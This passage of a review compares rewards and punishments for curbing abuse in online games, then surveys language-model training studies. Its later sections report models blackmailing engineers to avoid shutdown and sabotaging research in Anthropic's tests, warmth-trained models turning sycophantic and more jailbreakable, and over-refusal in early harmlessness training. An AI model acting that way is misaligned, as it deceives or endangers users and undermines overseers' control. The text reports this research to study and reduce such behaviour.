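This matters when judging a courtesy reward by how much courtesy it produces. Suppose people respond to 20 hateful posts and 80 harmless ones, and a nudge raises the harmless responses to 100. The hateful share falls from 20% to about 17%, although people still respond to 20 hateful posts. A game could improve in the same way if players gave more honours and compliments after each match but no fewer insults during it.

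The researchers suggested that harmless material might crowd out harmful material. This is plausible on a social media feed, where people have limited time and a ranking system can promote popular posts. It is less plausible in a team game, because a compliment to one teammate doesn't stop someone else from typing a slur. The study also measured how people responded to others' posts, not whether they wrote hateful ones themselves, so it can't rule out an effect on players' own speech.

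### Gratitude and rewards for helping

In *Investigating the Role of Gratitude and Self-Reflection in Online Gaming Toxicity*, Zagal (2025) tried to make abusive players more appreciative, recruiting 20 League players who described themselves as toxic. They played normally for two weeks and, after each session, answered a survey about their behaviour and wellbeing. In the second week, a randomly chosen group also had to express gratitude for something about the game, while the others wrote about things they had noticed.

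Zagal concluded that gratitude exercises changed how players interpreted their matches but may not reduce toxicity on their own. The study was too small to show whether they do, because with ten people in each group it could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. That is roughly four times the effect of praise on motivation that Deci and colleagues found. Players also judged their own toxicity, and having just been asked to feel grateful might have changed how they judged it. Zagal proposed prompting players during the match instead, for example after their character dies, which is closer to when many of them lose their temper.

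*Video game rewards study reveals gamer good Samaritans* (2024) describes an experiment by Blake Kammermann and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology that tested whether rewarding players for kindness undermines it. Almost 200 people played a short game set in a zombie apocalypse, in which they could spend some of their coins on a bottle of water for a thirsty man. The researchers promised one group a reward, surprised another with a reward afterwards, and told a third to expect none. After the game, participants could donate to charity.

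Sixty-one people helped when promised a reward, 59 when the reward was a surprise, and 55 when there was none. If the groups were of similar size, the great majority helped in each, so a reward could not have increased helping by much. People who had helped Bruce were more likely to donate, whether or not they had received a reward.

The link between helping Bruce and donating does not show that helping made anyone more generous. The researchers assigned the rewards at random, but players chose whether to help, and generous people are likely to both help and donate. Two earlier experiments, with 270 and 185 players, had found that voluntary helpers donated more and that the absence of a reward increased donations, as we would expect if prizes weaken people's own motives. The Queensland experiment, which partly repeated that work, found a link between helping and donating with or without a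 reward. So the worry that an Honor costume will make courteous players less courteous has mixed support, even in experiments designed to look for something like it.

Neither set of experiments involved abuse. Buying water for Bruce, a fictional character, costs a player a few coins, and the player has no reason to be angry with him, as they might be with a teammate who had just lost them a ranked match.

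### The missing comparison

Two very large trials and a flawed but substantial quasi-experiment now provide causal evidence that restrictions reduce misconduct. No evidence of similar quality exists for courtesy rewards in online games. Messages and gratitude exercises are positive approaches, but they don't reward players for behaving well, and the Queensland rewards were for helping a character in a single-player story.

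Marques, Schumann and Mariconti (2024) wrote in *Positive behaviour interventions in online gaming* that nobody had yet explored such measures in online games. That overlooks Honor and endorsements, which millions of players had used for years, but it is close to true of controlled research. The researchers instead drew on 22 records from schools, workplaces and similar settings. All the approaches showed some benefit, to varying degrees.

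They thought two were suitable for games. In tootling, the opposite of tattling, people report one another's good deeds, which is almost exactly what players do when they use Honor. In the good behaviour game, groups compete for rewards, and each group wins or loses together based on how all its members behave. A multiplayer version could give a team a bonus if nobody on it broke the rules. Players would then have a reason to calm down an angry teammate, but also a new reason to get angry at a teammate who lost them the bonus. Results from schools may not carry over, because pupils in a class will see each other again the next day, while players in a random team usually part after half an hour.

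Proper tests of both rewards and restrictions are scarce. For a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Vrettis (2025) built a prototype that awards points and ranks for prosocial play, but the rewards were simulated. Li and colleagues cite a review of systems for reducing toxicity in games, which found that researchers had evaluated only a few with players and in commercial games. The abstract of *To Ban or to Restore?* (2026), a review of ways to repair harm between players, describes current moderation as heavily punitive, so companies have many more penalties than rewards to study.

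Practical obstacles don't fully explain the imbalance. Rewards should be easier to test than punishments, because an unrewarded control group is easier to justify than an unpunished one. Nobody suffers much if half the players wait a month for a new honour system. But rewards are meant to influence everyone, so a company has to measure the whole community, whereas a trial of suspensions only has to follow people moderators have already identified.

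No published trial appears to have assigned some players to a courtesy reward and others to a restriction and compared how much abuse each group produced. Riot's message experiment came closest. The meta-analysis by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange compared how rewards and punishments affect cooperation, not insults.

A direct comparison would need four groups, given the reward, the restriction, both or neither. The groups with both and neither are needed because a reward might work only when abuse is also restricted, or might add nothing once it is. To detect a difference as large as the one between one-hour and one-day restrictions on Roblox, a company would need about 9,300 offenders in each group, and more if it randomised whole servers instead of individuals. Roblox enrolled more than 20 times that number per group in under a month.

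The choice of measure could determine whether mutes or rewards appear to work better. Mutes are bound to look better if the company counts abusive messages during the mute, as are rewards if it counts compliments. A fair trial would count abuse per hour played, across all of a person's accounts, and continue for some weeks after both the mute and the reward had ended. Developers of chat assistants can make this kind of comparison more easily than game companies, because they can train copies of the same model in different ways and give every copy the same requests.

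## What players report and where the abuse goes

Company figures and trials count the abuse that software, moderators or other players flag. Interviews, surveys and recorded matches can reveal abuse that nobody flagged and help explain why players give honours. They are less reliable for estimating how common that abuse and those reasons are, because most samples are small and consist of volunteers.

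### What players give honours for

For the master's thesis *GG <3* at Utrecht University, Ioannou asked 511 players how they commended one another through Honor in League of Legends and endorsements in Overwatch, and what they considered a positive interaction. Ioannou sorted the answers into 12 themes and found a gap between how players used these systems and what they called positive behaviour. The real gap may be wider, because people tend to describe their own habits as better than they are.

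Around 2022, Riot gave honourable players a reward called Honor Recall, which they could show off during a match. Riot hoped that a clearer link between Honor and its reward would encourage people to honour good behaviour instead of good play. TimTamMonster reported that players then felt better about one another's behaviour but gave honours exactly as they had before. Riot's explanation was that players behaved better to earn the reward but had no reason to vote differently, because the reward didn't depend on whom they honoured. That is plausible but untested. Riot had also made chat after the match optional, which could have improved players' mood by itself.

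An honour given for skill is weak evidence of courtesy. Suppose 10% of players are abusive, and 70 of every 100 honours are given for skill or in trades, regardless of how the recipients treat others. Abusive players would receive seven of those 70. Even if the other 30 all went to courteous players, an abusive player would still receive about two-thirds as many honours as a courteous one. An abusive player who was very good at the game could easily receive more.

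Some scoring rules weaken the signal further. In League, if everyone on a team honours someone, each of them gains extra Honor, so players have a reason to honour a teammate even if no one deserved it. Vrettis lists several flaws in Overwatch's endorsements. Friends could not originally endorse each other, so someone who always played with friends could lose standing however courteous they were. Players also favoured teammates in certain roles. Reports lowered a player's standing even if an investigation cleared them, so malicious players could harm innocent ones with false reports.

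*Community codes of conduct as proactive intervention for toxicity in games* (Kowert, 2026) reviewed 84 articles and concluded that it was unclear how effective honour systems were. Some players complained that the prize made them distrust other people's motives for being friendly.

But honouring good play may be less of a misuse than it looks. In *Less Talk, More Trust*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) observed 22 League players during ranked matches and asked them to explain their decisions about communicating. The players valued teammates who were committed to the match, and they judged commitment more by actions than by words. They took frequent communication as a sign of trouble, regardless of its content. Someone who honours a teammate for defending a tower to the end may therefore be thanking them for consideration as well as skill. A reward that increased friendly chat could also make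 some teammates uneasy.

### From chat to pings and sabotage

In games, researchers have measured only one kind of displacement, the switch to spare accounts in the Roblox trials. Evidence for other kinds comes from players' reports and from studies that describe abuse without comparing it before and after a restriction.

Players can abuse a teammate without typing a banned word, and pings are an obvious substitute for chat. *The Pleasure(s) of Griefing* (Gavagnin, Kato and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical League episode. After a player's character dies, a teammate covers the spot with question-mark pings, types a line of gibberish and moves their own character into the dead player's part of the map as an ironic way of blaming them. *You suck, pls uninstall* (Wartna, 2023) likewise describes players harassing a teammate by triggering the same sound repeatedly.

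Moderation software has mostly examined chat logs, according to Gavagnin and colleagues. Nexø and Kristiansen (2023) note in *Players Don't Die, They Respawn* that most studies of abuse in League have also focused on text. They instead studied screen recordings from Danish players to see why some deaths led to abuse and others didn't, and found that it depended partly on the situation and on how players normally interacted. All their volunteers were men, who may see less of the abuse that women receive.

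A mute has displaced abuse into pings only if the player sends more hostile pings than before. Suppose a player used to send ten insults and ten hostile pings per match, and a mute removes the insults. If the player still sends ten hostile pings, the mute has failed to stop that abuse but hasn't moved any. If the player now sends 15, some of the abuse has moved. Gavagnin and colleagues found that pings, chat and movement usually occur together in toxic episodes, so we should expect many hostile pings even if muting causes no displacement. Their software detects pings and characters' positions in video recordings and matches them with the chat. Researchers could use it to compare hostile pings before and after a mute, but so far Gavagnin and colleagues have presented it as a method for finding abuse.

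A Kotaku writer complained that muting an abusive League teammate didn't help much because the hostility immediately showed in the teammate's play. But when one player mutes another, the abuser can still type and may not know about the mute. The sabotage probably comes from the same anger as the insults and would have happened without the mute.

Players also sabotage matches for reasons unrelated to chat. In *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015) explain that a losing League team could surrender only if at least four of its five members agreed. When the vote failed, players who wanted to give up might stop playing or die on purpose, either to end the match sooner or to persuade the others to surrender. A company that saw sabotage rise after a new mute policy would have to rule out causes like this before blaming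 the policy.

It would also have to recognise sabotage, which is much harder than finding a slur. *ActorLens* (2023), which draws on six months of meetings with three experts from the company that operates League's mobile version, gives dying on purpose as a common example. Less obvious cases can require someone to rewatch the match. *Towards an Exploratory Visual Analytics System for Griefer Identification in MOBA Games* (2023) describes one from a multiplayer online battle arena, League's genre. A player assigned to protect teammates spent more than 30 seconds alone in enemy territory collecting resources while the rest of the team fought and lost the decisive battle. The reviewer judged this deliberate, but a beginner might do the same by mistake.

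Because of this difficulty, a company can easily punish insults and miss the conduct that provoked them. Dot Esports reported that Hai Lam, a former professional League player, received a ten-game chat restriction after insulting two teammates who had stopped playing partway through a match. Many players complained at the time that Riot did too little about people who ruined matches.

### From game chat to outside services

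Players can also move their conversations to Discord, a voice and text chat service that game companies don't moderate. When Activision reported a 67% fall in repeat voice offences, Dot Esports' *Call of Duty's anti-toxicity focus has made surviving lobbies easier than ever* suggested that offenders had changed their ways "or at least switch[ed] over to Discord". This was a journalist's aside, and Activision's figures can't show whether it was true.

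Discord is a poor substitute for in-game chat when a player wants to insult a stranger, because the stranger is usually not on the same server. A player who moves there to complain about a bad teammate is complaining to friends, and the teammate no longer hears it. Friends may still encourage one another to be abusive, and Morrier and colleagues found that abuse spreads much more readily within a party than between strangers.

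Abuse can more easily follow a person outside a game when the game's community organises on another service. Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi (2023), in *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities*, interviewed 23 people from Overwatch communities, including victims, offenders and moderators. The interviewees played on Blizzard's service but used Discord to discuss the game, find teammates and arrange matches. The study treated harm on the two services as one problem, but did not measure whether penalties on one increased abuse on the other.

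Counting abuse on an outside service doesn't show where it came from either. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) examined messages on Twitch, a site where people watch others play games live. Only a small share were toxic, and of those, over half were harassment and more than 10% were discriminatory. Viewers may write such messages whether or not a game restricts its own chat. To detect whether abuse moves from a game to Twitch, a researcher would have to follow the same people across both, or see whether abuse on Twitch rose when a particular game tightened its rules.

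Abuse can also drive its targets away. Kowert cites research in which players in toxic communities talked less, hid their identities or abandoned games. League limits its voice chat to teams that players have formed in advance. Lee and colleagues quote Riot as saying it hasn't extended voice chat to strangers because women and people of colour "get unfairly targeted by simply participating". This prevents a kind of abuse that Call of Duty has to moderate, but encourages players who want to talk to strangers to use services that Riot doesn't control.

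### From slurs to respellings and sarcasm

Players can get abuse past a filter by changing how they write it. Gavagnin and colleagues describe League players splitting a message across several lines and combining sarcastic remarks with repeated pings. Kowert adds that companies use different lists of forbidden words and update them at different intervals. A player may therefore need to disguise a slur in one game but not in another. Kowert also says that newer software still has trouble with context.

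These examples show that players use such tricks, but not that filters make them do it more often, since sarcasm existed before filters. To measure a change, researchers could ask people to mark hostile messages in chat from before and after a new filter, without telling them which was which. The results would still depend on who read the chat. Kwak and colleagues found large differences between the players who reported abuse in League and the neutral players who later judged it in the Tribunal. Vrettis also cites research in which players dismissed sincere praise as sarcasm. "Nice play" after a mistake can hurt a player who reacts that way, even when the teammate means it kindly.

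### What happened after Reddit's mass ban

Better measurements exist outside games. In June 2020 Reddit, a site of user-run forums, closed about 2,000 of them over persistent hate and abuse. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, studied 16,540 regular members of the 15 most popular closed forums. They compared these members' comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban, using software that gave each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A comparison group of 16,937 people from three large forums that stayed open helped separate the ban's effects from changes across the site.

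| | Members of closed forums | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped posting on Reddit | 15.6% | About 2% |
| Earlier toxicity of those who left | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| Toxicity of those who stayed, before the ban | 0.147 | 0.120 |
| Toxicity of those who stayed, after the ban | 0.141 | 0.119 |

The average toxicity of affected users who stayed fell by 4.1%. Most changed little, but among those who changed a lot, more became worse than better. About 5% raised their toxicity score by more than 0.1. Cima and colleagues describe this as an increase of over 70%, but that percentage is relative to the average score. For someone who started at 0.3, a rise of 0.1 is an increase of a third.

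Some people's scores would have risen anyway, because tone varies over time. But the spread of scores grew about three times as much among the affected users as in the comparison group, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain all of the increase. The pattern also held among people who posted regularly in both periods. Cima and colleagues thought these users had limited influence, because most did not post more or attract more attention than before.

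How much of the abuse disappeared depends mainly on what the people who left Reddit did next. If everyone had posted equally often, leavers would account for more than four-fifths of the fall in toxicity on Reddit, and better behaviour by those who stayed would account for the rest. Cima and colleagues presumed that many leavers had moved to other platforms, but did not follow them. If all the leavers continued their abuse elsewhere, most of the apparent improvement would be abuse that had moved to other platforms.

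Other research makes that unlikely. Cima and colleagues cite a study by Horta Ribeiro and others that did follow people from banned Reddit forums to new sites. They became far less active there, although one group became much more toxic and radical. The 2020 ban also does not appear to have increased commenting elsewhere on Reddit. Affected users posted 32% fewer comments outside the closed forums than before, while the comparison group posted 28% fewer.

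This resembles the crime research, in which displacement was usually smaller than the reduction at the target. The forum finding may overstate how much displacement would occur in a team game, because members of a closed forum can regroup on another site with the same audience, while a muted League player can't bring four randomly assigned teammates to another game. The small group that got worse is more worrying for games, because one furious player can spoil a match for nine others.

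### Whether players think punishment is fair

Cima and colleagues call the users who became much more toxic "resentful", but they inferred this from comments without asking the users. Interviews with game players show widespread distrust of moderation. Yin, Shen and Xiao (2026), in *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback*, surveyed 98 people who had used reporting systems and held follow-up interviews with 19 players. Players reported others partly for revenge and partly to improve the community, but doubted that reporting would always achieve either. Their confidence depended on the developer's reputation, whether they could see what happened to a report, and whether the company's rules matched the community's standards.

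Kowert similarly found that players generally considered reporting tools ineffective, although 85% in one survey said they used them. Those who had been through moderation described confusing procedures and inconsistent penalties. Some suspected that companies did not want to punish paying customers. League players also admitted reporting people for playing badly, so reports, like honours, partly measure skill.

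Companies' formal transparency reports do little to settle these doubts. Kowert found that they mainly counted detected violations and punishments, and that none compared its results with earlier years.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that punishment also focused offenders on their own penalty instead of the damage they had caused, and left victims without support. They explored restorative justice, in which a willing offender and victim meet with a trained facilitator to discuss the harm and how to repair it. Some victims and offenders wanted something like this, but the researchers found cultural, technical and resource-related obstacles. A company would struggle to arrange a meeting after every insult between strangers in a half-hour match.

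An easier way to draw attention to the harm is to show offenders their own words. More players avoided another offence when Riot's reform cards included the offending chat. That fits what players say about needing to understand a penalty. But nobody appears to have tested whether players who consider a penalty unfair are more likely to sabotage matches or move their abuse elsewhere.

### Whether rewards displace abuse

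No published study appears to have examined whether courtesy rewards displace abuse. Research on rewards usually measures good conduct, which can increase without any fall in abuse. Vrettis, for example, had 16 people play one of three team games in two sessions. Before the second session, they saw which considerate actions earned points and how they had scored in the first. They then performed significantly more of these actions, and a wider variety. The study had no control group, and participants knew what the system rewarded. It also did not compare how often they insulted anyone.

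Rewards give players a reason to be courteous to the people who can reward them. In Overwatch 2, opponents can't endorse a player, so someone could be courteous to teammates and insult opponents instead. Vrettis acknowledges that players may only pretend to be nice, but considers this better than toxicity and thinks it could become a habit. A company could test whether it does by checking if players who earn more endorsements also become more courteous to opponents.

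## Training experiments on language models

Some experiments that train copies of one language model in different ways have greatly reduced abusive text. Several also found a problem that the main measure missed, such as poor handling of minority dialects, needless refusals or more factual errors.

### Removing toxic text and blocking toxic output

Early experiments relied mostly on restriction. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) took a model trained on C4, a large collection of web text, and tried removing toxic documents from the training text, filtering the output, and steering the model away from toxicity as it wrote. The output filter sampled up to four continuations of a prompt and kept the first that a classifier labelled safe, or the least toxic if none passed.

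The researchers had each version write 25 continuations of every prompt, then scored them with Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 counted as toxic.

| Version | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filtering of training text | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
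| Both | 8% | 1% |

Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the passages that the classifier still rated as likely toxic to be false alarms. Of the passages it flagged from the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the classifier's score might therefore have taught the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

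The researchers also measured loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. The strictest filter removed 78% of the training documents, so loss was likely to rise somewhat on any subject. But it rose more for text about actresses than for text about actors, although the unmodified model had predicted both equally well. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English.

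An output filter can be biased without raising a language model's loss much. Welbl and colleagues proved an upper bound on this increase. If a filter let through only one in 100 passages about women, it would add at most 0.046 per token to the loss on a 100-token passage. The unmodified model's loss on text about actors and actresses was about 3.4, so a developer could easily overlook the change.

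In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar problems when they tried four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, a version of loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. One steering method made perplexity 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, but 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

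Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting of another steering method, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers compared the models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models' continuations were less toxic but worse, especially for prompts in African-American English, where the models tended to change the subject.

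Xu and colleagues blamed the data behind the toxicity classifiers. People who label comments often mistake unfamiliar African-American English for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. All four methods used such data, directly or through a classifier. The methods made the models less useful to people who are often targets of abuse, though they did not move abuse elsewhere.

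### Keeping toxic text in early training

In experiments by Welbl and colleagues, filtering the training text also made toxicity slightly harder to detect from the model's internal activity. This may be a drawback, because some methods of preventing abuse depend on the model having a clear internal representation of it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had seen more toxic text would be easier to detoxify later.

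Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of clean text from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic, including steering, which finds the internal direction associated with toxicity and pushes the model's activity away from that direction as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores, out of 100, on prompts that include hostile text about 13 demographic groups.

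| Later treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic. The difference was small after training on example answers but large after preference training.

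Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so a rare concept shares its direction with others. If toxicity overlaps with an unrelated concept, pushing against toxicity also disturbs that concept. They first showed in a tiny artificial model that a rare pattern overlapped less with others as its share of the training data grew. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts than from that of a model trained without them.

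Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity score but raised the loss of the model trained with 10% 4chan text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. More toxic training text did not always help, since toxicity after steering rose again once the share of 4chan posts passed 10%. Anyone who obtained the model and turned off the steering would also have a more toxic model than if the developer had used only clean text.

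The scores came from Perspective API, the classifier that gave many false alarms in the earlier work. The overall loss also can't show whether steering made the model worse at discussing the 13 groups. The experiment gives good reason to question blanket filtering of training text, but developers can't use results from a one-billion-parameter model to decide how much abuse to leave in the data for a modern assistant.

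### Helpfulness, harmlessness and over-refusal

Preference training lets developers encourage useful answers as well as discourage harmful ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did both at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked to a model that gave two answers at each step. When they asked for help with ordinary tasks, they chose the more helpful answer. In other conversations, they tried to provoke abusive language or get help with something harmful, such as robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful answer.

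Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, because a harmless refusal is often unhelpful and helping a bank robber does harm. Reward models trained mainly to judge one goal did much worse than chance when judging the other. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models. Assistants trained for both goals were still very helpful, and were much harder to provoke into harmful replies than those trained only to help.

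Earlier versions had gone too far towards harmlessness. They gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this problem, which is closely related to over-refusal, arose because an assistant can score very well on harmful prompts by saying that it can't answer. To do that, it only has to learn to recognise what looks harmful, which is easier than learning how to help.

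The way the researchers collected data made this worse. Each conversation continued from the answer chosen as the more harmful of two, so the data came to include many bad replies and few good ones to a user who kept making harmful requests. The choice itself was not the problem, since it also identified the less harmful answer.

The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. But their data mostly taught the assistant what to avoid, as muting does for a player in a game. They partly corrected this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply to harmful requests.

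Training also made the models write more positively about every racial and religious group in one test. The researchers found it harder to tell whether the differences between groups had changed.

### Rewarding safe and useful answers

For years, OpenAI taught the models in ChatGPT either to comply with a request or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how this could fail. They used two slightly different wordings to ask o3, an OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it sounded more suspicious.

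OpenAI's replacement, which it used in GPT-5, evaluates the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety and the other for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a safe alternative.

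Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but not practical instructions. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Broad overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

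Multiplying the scores gives little reward for a bare refusal and none for clearly dangerous help. It can also favour a small violation if the extra detail makes the answer much more useful, as in the third row, so the safety score has to fall steeply near the limit. The safety score must also cover polite harms such as condescension, or the training may reward them.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini. They had the same design and amount of safety training, and their training data differed only in that one learned to refuse and the other learned safe completions. Each version answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt, and another model graded the answers.

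The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two versions were similarly safe overall on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Among the malicious requests, the safe-completion version was safer on those for hateful content but slightly less safe on those for help with wrongdoing.

On malicious requests, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this increase comes from the scale, which gave a bare refusal 1 point, general safety information 2 and a concrete alternative 3. A model that adds an alternative to every refusal will score higher even if users don't want the alternatives.

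Human judgements are better evidence that the answers were more useful. OpenAI had outside reviewers compare the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without telling them which model had written which. The reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. They also rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. The safe-completion version gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers.

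Safe-completion training also seemed to reduce over-refusal. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some that looked dangerous but were harmless, the two versions were equally safe, but the safe-completion version's safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues found larger gains when they compared GPT-5 with o3, but those models differed in many other ways.

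This is strong evidence that an assistant can refuse less bluntly without becoming less safe. It doesn't show whether reward works better than punishment, because the new method both rewarded useful alternatives and penalised unsafe answers according to their severity. Zhu and colleagues tested rewards and penalties separately, but only on mathematics problems. A similar test for courtesy would have to count refusals and harmful answers that are politely worded, as well as insults.

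*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the model's decisions to refuse but steers the wording towards something more constructive.

### Training models to be warm

Companies increasingly want chat assistants to sound friendly, which is their closest equivalent to courtesy between players. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else changes when a model becomes warmer. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style without changing its meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

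The warm models made more errors than the original models on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions and 4.9 points higher on general knowledge. The paper's main estimate is an average increase of 7.43 points, although its abstract gives a range of 10 to 30.

Adding personal remarks to the questions changed the size of the gap.

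| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In an example from the paper, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. The warm model's reply contains no insult and would probably score very well on a toxicity test.

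Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models gave shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7 points higher after adjusting for length.

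The training replies might still have contained a few facts softened to please the user. Ibrahim and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 rewrites against the originals. If one rewrite in 50 had such a change, a sample of that size would miss every case about 36% of the time. But developers who used a model to make their training data warmer could introduce the same errors, so the result would still matter in practice.

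This training did not use ratings, so the errors can't have come from raters who preferred flattery during it. The researchers suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that models learn this association from human text. Raters who prefer agreement to correction could then strengthen it. Simply instructing three of the models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

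It is less clear whether warmth also makes models easier to misuse. The warm models in the Nature study refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warmth training made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A model may refuse an openly harmful request but still comply with a jailbreak, which could explain the difference.

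Cheung and Yang also changed the training conversations so that a warm assistant tried to calm disagreeable users. This addresses a weakness in ordinary warmth training, where friendliness may often come with agreement. An assistant needs examples of being kind to someone while disagreeing with them, just as an angry player needs to learn to criticise a teammate without insulting them.

### From chat to tasks with tools

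An assistant that behaves well in chat may not do so when it works as an agent, using tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. In 2025, Anthropic described tests in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to prevent a shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time.

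*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour was chat without tools, which had worked while people mostly used the models for chat. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of the training on another model, bad behaviour in the agentic tests fell only slightly before levelling off.

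Harm in agentic tasks did not increase, so chat training did not displace harm into them. The effect resembles a mute that stops a player's insults but leaves the same ten hostile pings per match. As with displacement, though, the assistant looks safe to anyone who tests only chat and may still do serious harm when it has tools.

Anthropic then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

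| Extra training | Average rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discussed its values | 3% |
| Conversations advising users about ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training the model on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even when the situations were very similar to the tests. Answers that also explained why the behaviour was right worked much better. Riot saw a similar result when it gave punished players more detail about their offence. However, an explanation can change a player's mind, whereas it may help a model by making the training examples more informative.

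The advice conversations suggest that chat training can improve agentic behaviour. They contained no tools, and the user, rather than the assistant, faced the dilemma. But training on about 3 million tokens of them worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

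More varied training also helped. Anthropic added tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises, although the model never needed to use the tools. This produced a small but significant improvement on the agentic tests.

Training on situations close to a test can also make the test less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail after such training, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this approach can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. A developer who trained an assistant on prompts from a standard toxicity test would run the same risk.

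All these tests involved serious misconduct in invented situations, so they are only indirect evidence about insults or demeaning remarks. They do show that developers should test an assistant in each kind of work it will do.

### From listed principles to reasons

The written principles in these experiments came from Claude's constitution, a document that Anthropic uses in training. Claude models use it to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and this data helps train later models. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that one of them was to choose the least racist or sexist response.

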